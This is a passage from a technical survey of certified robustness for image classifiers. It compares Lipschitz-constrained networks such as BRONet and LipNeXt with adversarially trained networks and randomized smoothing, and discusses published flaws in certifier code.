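Most of the bounds so far are for networks that were analysed only after training. Controlling the bound during training can make the certificates far more useful. In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) compared several versions of a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary version had a bound of 27,000 and certified no test image at a radius of 0.141. Three training methods that control the bound reduced it to between 2.5 and 6.3, and these networks certified between 49% and 68% of the images. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) fell from 84.6% to between 64% and 76%.

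The radius of 0.141 is 36/255, a common test radius in this field. A perturbation of this size can change any 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by one step each on the 256-level scale, or a single value by 36 steps.

### Three ways to impose a bound

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the constraint acts, which can be the loss, the formula for the weights or the optimiser.

A penalty in the loss discourages large norms. Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, are trained with a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which is zero when every singular value of the weight matrix W is 1. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. During training, the classification loss also changes the weights, so the singular values only come close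 to 1, and a certificate has to use the norms of the trained weights.

A parameterisation makes it impossible to break the limit. For each layer, the network stores an unrestricted matrix θ and computes the weights from it, using a formula whose result always has a spectral norm of at most 1. The simplest formula divides θ by its spectral norm. Another is exp(θ − θᵀ), which always gives an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that preserves the length of every vector. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ has the form [0, a; −a, 0], and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a, whatever value training gives a.

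*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which uses reflections. Its formula reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of θ's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. The drawback of parameterisations is that the network has to compute the formula at every training step and pass gradients through it.

The third way is to start with orthogonal weights and use an optimiser that keeps them orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) multiply each weight matrix by a small rotation at every step, instead of adding a correction to it. An exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, but for small steps the first few terms of its series are enough. In two dimensions, using three terms for a rotation of 0.03 radians lengthens a vector by one part in ten million. Ten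 thousand such steps would lengthen it by 0.1%, so Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data. Their billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters.

### Why orthogonal weights keep the bound tight

Capping every layer's spectral norm at 1 gives a valid Lipschitz bound of 1, but the bound can still be loose if the layers are misaligned. Suppose one layer shrinks the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector to a tenth, and the next layer does the same to the second coordinate. The true Lipschitz constant is then 0.1, so the radii certified with the bound of 1 are about a tenth of those the true constant would give.

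Orthogonal layers avoid this because they have no weak directions. Each layer preserves the length of every vector, and so does any product of them. The activation function must also preserve length. ReLU erases changes in negative values, so LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries and leaves the others unchanged. The slope is then always 1 or −1, so a small perturbation keeps its length.

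Every LipNeXt block therefore preserves the length of small perturbations at almost every input. The product bound and the true Lipschitz constant of the stacked blocks are both exactly 1, however many blocks the network has. Only the final pooling and classification layers can make the network's bound larger than its true constant.

Hu and colleagues note that three kinds of layer become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, although their design guarantees only a norm of at most 1.

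### Why the loss must enlarge margins

The certified radius depends on the margin as well as the bound, so a tight bound does not guarantee useful certificates. Kuang and colleagues illustrate this with digit experiments, in which they trained networks under ten limits on the product bound, from 10 to 100, adjusting a penalty until the bound met the limit. Their cosine-and-sine activation, called quadrature, gave the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits, but a residual design called CPL did better at the three tightest.

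Using ReLU with the same penalty raised the loss sixfold at a limit of 10 but less than doubled it at 100, where the ReLU version still had a lower loss than all four of the more elaborate designs compared. Penalising the product bound therefore seems to account for much of the success at loose limits, while the activation function matters more at tight ones.

Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, so the lower losses made little difference to accuracy. Kuang and colleagues do not report certified accuracy, but we can estimate typical radii from the training loss. If only one rival class matters, a margin of M gives a cross-entropy loss of about e^(−M).

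| Limit on the bound | Quadrature network's training loss | Implied margin | Implied certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 × 10^-4 | 7.5 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 8.4 × 10^-9 | 18.6 | 0.13 |

The network with the higher limit has a loss 65,000 times lower, but its implied radius is a quarter as large. Minimising a loss can therefore make certificates worse unless the loss depends on the bound.

GloRo, a training method from 2021, does this by adding an extra class that stands for "not certified". As Brau and colleagues describe it, the extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, where L is the network's bound and ε is the radius we want to certify. The top class scores higher than the extra class exactly when its margin over the runner-up is large enough to certify that radius.

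In the earlier example, the scores are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse, and the bound is 1. For a radius of 1, the extra class scores 3 + 1.41 = 4.41. This is below cat's score, so the prediction is certified. For a radius of 1.5, the extra class scores 5.12, which is above cat's score, so the prediction is not certified.

During training, the extra class always counts as a wrong answer. The network can reduce the loss by raising the correct score, lowering the runner-up's or lowering L, so GloRo needs no separate penalty on the bound. Kuang and colleagues point to a side finding of the GloRo paper that the product bound became tight under this pressure. (A later audit found errors in GloRo's code.)

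A network with a small bound can change its scores only slowly as the input changes, so it cannot give every image a wide margin. Later loss functions differ mainly in how they distribute the available margin. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, sets the required margin over each incorrect class separately. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margins already comfortably exceed the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

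### Two classifiers with equal accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether networks with smaller Lipschitz bounds are more robust in practice. They trained two small CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture, which has three weight matrices and 256 neurons per hidden layer. Both classifiers are about 45% accurate, but one has a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, measured in the root-mean-square norm.

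In the Euclidean norm, the bounds are about 0.87 and 435. If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, certifying an image at a radius of 0.141 requires a margin of 0.17 in the first network and 87 in the second.

Newhouse and colleagues then attacked both networks on 2,000 test images, with perturbations of increasing Euclidean length. The network with the low bound lost accuracy more gradually and stayed more accurate under larger perturbations. Its average probability for the correct class started lower than the other network's but declined slowly, while the other's dropped sharply. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no certified accuracy for either network.

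The bound was not the only difference between the two networks:

| | Bound of 15.2 | Bound of 7,618.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Muon | AdamW |
| Control on the weights | soft cap on norms at 3 | weight decay of 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.23 | 0.0081 |

Any of these differences could have affected robustness. To separate their effects, we would need attack results for a network trained with Muon and no cap, and for one trained with AdamW and a cap. Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small classifiers with many combinations of optimiser and constraint, but report attacks on only this pair.

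The ratio of 500 between the bounds does not measure relative robustness either, because part of it may come from the scale of the scores, which affects the bound but not the predictions. The first network's lower starting probabilities fit with smaller scores. The experiment is consistent with the theory, but it does not show how much of the added robustness came from the lower bound.

### Certified accuracy of current networks

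The strongest results come from networks that combine orthogonal layers with a margin loss. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt and BRONet. Some networks were also trained on AI-generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
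| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet's layers | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar sizes and without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. An older design called AOL still has the highest certified accuracy without generated images at a radius of 0.424 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

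ImageNet is much harder, with 1,000 classes and larger photographs. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 0.141 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 0.141 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 0.141 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
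| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These certificates are not vacuous, since random guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time. But they cover only small changes. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.141 covers one-step changes to at most 1,296 of them (less than 1%), and a radius of 1 covers such changes to at most 65,025 (43%).

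LipNeXt's size gives it a modest advantage at the smaller radius. With generated images in training, BRONet comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt in certified accuracy while using about a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's lead over earlier Lipschitz networks is larger at a radius of 1, where the previous best in the comparison, LiResNet with 51 million parameters, reached 14.2% certified accuracy.

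### Shifts in place of attention

LipNeXt takes much of its overall design from transformers but leaves out attention, which is hard to bound tightly even when its weights stay fixed. The network still needs some other way to combine information from different parts of an image.

Suppose an image is divided into 196 tokens and we perturb one of them. If every token attends only to the perturbed one, the change appears in all 196 outputs, and its total length grows by a factor of √196 = 14. If every token spreads its attention evenly, each output receives 1/196 of the change, and the total length shrinks by a factor of 14. A bound must allow for the first case, even if the network is usually closer to the second. Changes in the attention weights add to the sensitivity.

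Each LipNeXt block mixes the channels, which are the features stored at every position, with an orthogonal matrix. To move information between positions, it then shifts one sixteenth of the channels up by one position and the same share down, left and right, leaving three quarters in place. Values shifted past one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of every vector exactly.

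Hu and colleagues point out that a small convolution filter acting on one channel can preserve all lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. If the filter had several non-zero weights, an image could contain two bright pixels placed so that their filtered copies overlap at a single point, and the overlap would make the output longer or shorter than the input.

Without the shifts, the 256-million-parameter network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.141 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. But a shift moves information the same way for every image, whereas attention can draw on different distant regions depending on the image.

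### Have any transformers been certified?

Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Two papers look like exceptions.

In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) certify 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.141, or 65.2% with generated training images. They describe their network as transformer-based, but it uses shifts instead of attention, so the results do not show that a network with attention can be certified.

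Those percentages may also be too high. Menon and colleagues trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and they multiply the Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate when they certify. This reduction is unjustified because they used PyTorch, which keeps all neurons active at test time and does not scale them down. At their highest dropout rate, 0.6, the reduction would make every certified radius 2.5 times as large. That rate gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy in their tests, and they attribute the high certified accuracy to the reduction.

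Gupta and Verma do keep attention, using the squared-distance form that Kim and colleagues proved has a finite bound. They start from a trained transformer and alternate between shrinking its weights and restoring its original outputs. At a radius of 0.141, they report certifying 33.1% of images in CIFAR-10 and 2.3% in Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are smaller than ImageNet's. They also tried 14 transformers on full ImageNet, and certified 21.7% and 17.3% of images with the two smallest and none with the other twelve.

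Gupta and Verma's results therefore contradict the statement about radii, if it is taken literally. Their best ImageNet transformer and the largest LipNeXt have similar clean accuracy, at 57.9% and 57.0%, but LipNeXt's certified accuracy is almost twice as high at the same radius.

The transformer certificates are also doubtful. Gupta and Verma explain how they bound linear, convolutional and attention layers, but not layer normalisation, which standard vision transformers contain and which can have an extremely large Lipschitz constant. If their models kept it, the reported bounds are too low and the certificates are unproven. They also round the maximum slope of the GELU activation down to 1.12, although it is about 1.129.

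Attention may not be the only reason for the poor results, because Gupta and Verma's method also does nothing to widen margins. One of the transformers with no certified inputs had a bound of 72.9, while Menon and colleagues report certifying most CIFAR-10 images with a bound of 192. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that a margin loss could also improve certificates for networks with attention.

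### The cost in accuracy

An ordinary vision transformer with 304 million parameters classifies 82.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly in Gupta and Verma's tests. The best LipNeXt reaches 57.0% with more than six times as many parameters. The gap could come from the Lipschitz constraint, limited capacity or too little data.

Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant does not by itself force it to make mistakes. Béthune and colleagues showed that dividing the scores by a suitable number lowers the Lipschitz constant to 1 without changing any prediction. Accuracy falls when we also require certificates at a given radius. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.141 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The design and the photographs are the same, so most of this 16-point difference probably comes from requiring wider margins.

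The method used to enforce a Lipschitz limit can worsen a network's performance beyond any effect of the limit itself. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a norm learned during training. Quadrature networks had reconstruction errors 12% to 24% lower on the training images than principal component analysis, a purely linear method. Seven other kinds of constrained network did little or no better than the linear method. The constraint was the same for all of them, so it cannot explain why these seven did worse than the quadrature networks.

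Small classifiers may lose almost no accuracy. In Newhouse and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, networks trained with the best methods for capping weight norms came within one percentage point of an uncapped baseline's accuracy and had smaller Lipschitz bounds. However, their language model with a bound of 10 had only about half the original's accuracy.

The clearest evidence on capacity comes from networks that Hu and colleagues trained on 400 ImageNet classes for a radius of 1. Making a 32-block network four times as wide, which gives it about 16 times as many parameters, raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks left certified accuracy at about 27%. On the full dataset, doubling the parameters from one to two billion raised each accuracy by only about one percentage point. Limited capacity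 therefore explains some of the loss, but enlarging the networks further in these ways would close the gap very slowly.

On CIFAR-10, data seems to matter more. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.424 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which wide margins on the training images do not carry over to new ones. Adding generated images to the larger network's training data raised its clean accuracy by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. With the generated images, doubling the size of that network improved every measure.

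More data also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. On ImageNet, generated images added about three points to both of BRONet's accuracies. Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks without generated images and left larger image collections to future work, so it is still unclear how much of LipNeXt's remaining gap more data would close.

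## Certified accuracy compared with accuracy under attack

A network's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack. These bounds hold only if both figures are for the same network, norm, radius and test inputs. If certified accuracy is then higher than accuracy under attack, the proof or the code must contain an error.

### One network measured both ways

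*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for a medium-sized BRONet, one of the 1-Lipschitz networks from the previous section. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard suite of four searches. Two follow the network's gradient to raise the loss, one looks for the nearest misclassified image, and one tries random changes using only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. In the table, each range runs from certified accuracy to accuracy under attack. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

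| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.141 | Radius 0.282 | Radius 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 69.9% to 76.1% | 55.3% to 69.7% | 40.4% to 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% | 40.0% to 47.3% | 28.7% to 41.0% | 19.4% to 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.0% | 29.2% to 36.3% | 19.7% to 31.7% | 12.3% to 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widens from 6 percentage points at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. Certified accuracy at a given radius is roughly equal to accuracy under attack at about twice that radius. For example, certified accuracy is 69.9% at a radius of 0.141, and accuracy under attack is 69.7% at twice that radius. Interpolating between the other entries, the ratio of the two radii at equal accuracy is 2.0 to 2.3 for the two CIFAR datasets and about 2.5 for Tiny ImageNet. For Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinary digit classifier,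 the median perturbation required for an attack was 80 times as long as the median certified radius.

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, attacked another 1-Lipschitz design, SLL, at radii of up to 1. At radius 1, their largest network was 39.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack. They first reported a certified accuracy of 27.3%, but their code added a small constant to avoid division by zero, so the layers were not strictly 1-Lipschitz. Two corrected versions certify 20.6% and 21.5%. The gap is therefore about 18 points, but this is approximate because the attack results are for the original networks. Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack could not have exposed the error, because even the incorrect certified accuracy was well below the accuracy under attack.

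### Loose proofs and weak attacks

In a single network, the gap can come from a loose proof or a weak attack, and the two numbers do not show how much comes from each. A complete verifier would settle this, because it either proves that an image is safe or finds a harmful perturbation. Brau and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so it is infeasible for large ones.

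Networks trained for a different kind of certificate offer some indirect evidence. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for each output score when every pixel value may change by up to a fixed amount, and trains the network to classify correctly across those ranges. TAPS, STAPS and SABR are later refinements. The BRONet paper lists published CIFAR-10 results for all four methods, in the ℓ∞ norm.

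| Network | ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| TAPS | 8/255 | 49.1% | 34.6% | 34.8% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

For the IBP network, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by only about one image in a thousand, so the proof is nearly tight and the attack succeeds on nearly every image that is vulnerable. Attacks can therefore come very close to the true worst case, which suggests that most of BRONet's gap is due to looseness in the proof. This evidence is not conclusive, because training a network to be easy to verify may also make it easy to attack.

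### Adversarial training

The networks with the highest accuracy under attack have no useful certificate at all. They come from adversarial training, which attacks the training images and teaches the network to classify the results correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this procedure on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

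1. Add a random perturbation within the limit to a training image.
2. For each pixel value, work out whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and move it by 2/255 in that direction.
3. Bring back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image, while also keeping the loss on the original image low.

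With the search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Brau and colleagues point out that the search may also miss the worst perturbation, so the training minimises only a lower bound on the worst possible loss. A network can therefore reach a very low training loss and still have harmful perturbations that the search never found.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached an accuracy of 74% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous best. They trained their network on 300 million generated images, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The record has since risen slightly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published defences. The best of the 98 networks tested at the same limit, a wide residual network that uses a method called MeanSparse, has an accuracy of 75.28%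 under attack and 93.6% on clean images. The average accuracy under attack is 53.4%.

More computation will not bring this figure close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from networks of many sizes that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. They estimated that people also score around 90% on the attacked images, and that a network would need about 10^30 operations to match them, which would take 25,000 current graphics processors some 3,000 years. People fall short because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels. A network that kept its original answer for those images would be wrong. The human study was small, so the 10% is rough, but it means that the ideal score at this limit is below 100% for certified accuracy as well as for accuracy under attack.

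### Why the headline figures are not comparable

BRONet's certified accuracy of about 70% and the record accuracy of 75% under attack refer to very different sets of perturbations. A limit of 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by eight steps at once. The Euclidean length of that change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about twelve times the limit of 0.141 common in work on Lipschitz networks.

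| Limit on the perturbation | Largest change to one value | Largest Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 0.141 | 36 steps | 0.141 |
| Euclidean, 0.424 | 108 steps | 0.424 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2 steps | 0.43 |
| Euclidean, 1 | 255 steps | 1 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 steps | 1.74 |

Neither of the two usual limits on perturbations includes the other. A perturbation within a Euclidean radius of 0.141 can change a single value by 36/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A network that withstands every perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit could therefore still fail within the Euclidean radius. The ℓ∞ limit would have to be at least 36/255 to cover every perturbation within that radius.

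A Euclidean certificate covers every perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 only if its radius is at least 1.74. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this requires a margin of √2 × 1.74, or 2.46. The BRONet paper plots the margins of three Lipschitz networks trained with different losses, and no margin exceeds 2.0. If these networks have a Lipschitz bound of 1, their certified radii are at most 1.41, too small to certify any image at 8/255 this way.

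The mismatch is worse for larger photographs. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks against perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Across an image's 150,528 values, such a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 6.1, which is 43 times the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images.

### The best networks for proofs and for attacks

RobustBench also has a CIFAR-10 category with a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which permits a fairer comparison. Bunzel counts 20 adversarially trained networks there, with an average accuracy of 76.4% under attack. The medium-sized BRONet has a certified accuracy of 40.4% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.424. We can split this 36-point difference using BRONet's own accuracy under attack.

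| Step | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| BRONet, certified at 0.424 | 40.4% | |
| BRONet, under attack at 0.424 | 62.6% | 22.2 points |
| Average adversarially trained network, under attack at 0.5 | 76.4% | 13.8 points |

The 22.2 points come from the looseness of BRONet's proof and any weakness in the attack. The other 13.8 points come from differences between the networks, and this part would be larger if both radii were 0.424. Much of it has little to do with perturbations, since the adversarially trained networks average 91.8% on clean images, nearly 11 points more than BRONet. Training data also contributes, because some of the leaderboard's networks had additional data, while this BRONet trained without generated images.

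Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but by less. Bunzel finds that adversarially trained networks lose an average of 3.5 points at the Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 7.6 points at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. These figures are inexact because about half of the architectures in the survey have only an approximate match. BRONet's clean accuracy, by comparison, is about 14 points below the 95% to 96% that ordinary wide residual networks reach.

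At the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, nearly all of the gap between the best certified accuracy and the best accuracy under attack comes from comparing different networks. The best certified accuracy in the earlier table is 35.3%, 40 points below the record under attack. For each certified network, however, the two accuracies differ by at most 0.4 points, so a tighter proof could raise its certified accuracy by no more than that. Euclidean training protects a large BRONet well against small ℓ∞ perturbations but poorly against large ones. Its accuracy under attack is 68.8% at 2/255, higher than that of the networks trained specifically for that limit, but falls to 21.0% at 8/255, below even the best certified accuracy.

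### How far to trust an attack

The main argument for proofs is that new attacks have often shown measured robustness to be wrong, but no future attack can lower the robustness that a valid certificate guarantees. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly show that a defence works against known attacks, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken it. One example is the defences accepted at the 2018 conference that Tsuzuku and colleagues mentioned. When later tested on a large set of published defences, AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of almost all of them.

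Some of the broken defences had only made adversarial examples harder to find, without removing them. Goodfellow's rounding step, which misled CLEVER, would also give a gradient-based attack a slope of zero, leaving it no direction to follow. Partly for this reason, AutoAttack includes a search that needs no gradient, and RobustBench tries to keep such defences off its leaderboard. These precautions make RobustBench's figures much more credible than tests run by a defence's developers, but a fixed suite of attacks still cannot be tailored to the peculiarities of each network.

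The argument for adversarial training is that its advantage is large. To reduce the record network at 8/255 to the best certified accuracy in the table, a new attack would have to fool it on more than half of the images that it still classifies correctly under AutoAttack. Recent improvements to established attacks have been much smaller than that. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a plain 40-step gradient search leaves accuracy only about one point higher than AutoAttack does. The adversarially trained network is therefore very likely more robust at this limit than any of the certified ones, though nobody can prove it. The comparison does not help when we need a guarantee about a particular image, because we cannot tell which of the adversarially trained network's predictions are safe.

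### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound without constraining the network. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs any base classifier on each copy, and returns the class that gets the most votes. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the base classifier. Brau and colleagues explain why the vote has a known Lipschitz bound even if the base classifier's own bound is enormous or infinite.

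Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let Φ⁻¹ convert a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

1. The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud by δ.
2. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. Each class's share of the vote therefore changes little, however erratic the base classifier is.
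3. The share changes most when the base classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ. In that case Φ⁻¹ of the share changes by exactly ‖δ‖/σ, so 1/σ is a Lipschitz bound for the converted share.
4. The leading class's converted share can fall by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount.

If the two classes have shares p₁ and p₂, the prediction is therefore safe within a radius of

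σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The radius is again a margin divided by a rate of change. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, it is 0.64. More noise gives a lower Lipschitz bound but makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, so the base classifier has to classify images with random changes far longer than the perturbations the certificate covers.

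Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the method estimates them by sampling. Suppose all N noisy copies receive the same label. A class with true share p would produce this result with probability p^N. If we accept a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/N).

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Share we can conclude | Certified radius for σ = 0.5 |
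|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable for security-critical uses. They also object that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. Most studies have therefore tested at most 1,000 images. The amount of computation is a serious drawback, since a Lipschitz network needs only one run. The error rate is easier to reduce than Hu and colleagues suggest. When the votes are unanimous, doubling the number of copies lowers the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million without reducing the radius, because p^(2N) is the square of p^N.

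Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet photographs at large radii than LipNeXt does. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) placed a diffusion model in front of a large pretrained classifier to remove the noise before each vote, and certified 71% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Neither of the largest LipNeXt networks can exceed about 41% at that radius, because one certifies only 41.2% at the smaller radius of 0.141, and the other, trained for a radius of 1, classifies only 41.0% of clean images correctly. Part of this 30-point difference comes from the stronger pretrained classifier, which smoothing could use without retraining it under a Lipschitz constraint.

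## What a valid bound leaves uncovered

Certified accuracy depends on software as well as a theorem. If a program makes a mistake in computing the Lipschitz bound or comparing it with the margin, it can certify a prediction that a small perturbation would change. Even a sound certificate covers only changes that are small in one chosen norm, and it doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

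### Flaws in a certifier's code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the published code for GloRo, the training method that adds a "not certified" class.

The first affects the calculation of spectral norms. The code repeatedly rescales a vector to length 1, adding 10^-9 to the length before dividing to avoid dividing by zero. (A similar safeguard invalidated the first certificates for SLL.) If a layer's weights are small enough, the added 10^-9 makes the computed norm too low. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but GloRo's code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58.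 Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

The second flaw is in how GloRo's code handles ties. When all the scores are equal, the input lies on a boundary between classes, so no positive radius is safe. The code discards every class with the top score before it looks for the next-highest score. In a complete tie, no classes are left, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that gives every class a score of 0, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for three image classifiers.

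The third flaw comes from rounding. With weights of about 10^-38, the code computed a Lipschitz bound of 0 and certified every prediction.

All three attacks require control over the weights or the inputs. Tobler and colleagues also wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. On three normally trained networks, it certified only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points fewer test images than GloRo's code did. The flaws therefore matter little for honestly trained networks, but a user who downloads a network from a stranger cannot rely on the original code.

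### Estimating a spectral norm from below or above

GloRo's code would be unsound even without these bugs, because it estimates spectral norms by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix M and then by M's transpose, and repeats. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current vector. The spectral norm is the largest such factor, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

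Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix with its transpose times itself, starting with MᵀM, which squares every singular value each round. It then takes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and is never smaller than the spectral norm. Finally, it takes one square root per round to undo the squaring. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others, so the overestimate shrinks quickly.

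For the matrix [3, 0; 0, 2], whose spectral norm is 3, the two methods give the following results when power iteration starts from (1, 1).

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

Power iteration started from (0, 1) would return 2 at every step, though a random start makes this very unlikely. Stopping too early is a more realistic danger. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of twelve layers, every certified radius is about 13% too large.

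Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration with exact fractions, which took 19 hours for their CIFAR-10 classifier. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reduced the time to about 20 seconds by using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven allowance for its rounding errors. The iterations are well worth running, because on Murray's networks simple formulas such as the Frobenius norm overstated each hidden layer's spectral norm by a factor of 4 to 16. This would have inflated the product bounds by a factor of 10^4 to 10^10.

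### Rounding inside the network

The proof behind a certificate treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. As Murray points out, no Lipschitz bound holds for the rounded network, because rounding may push two outputs apart by a fixed amount however close the inputs are.

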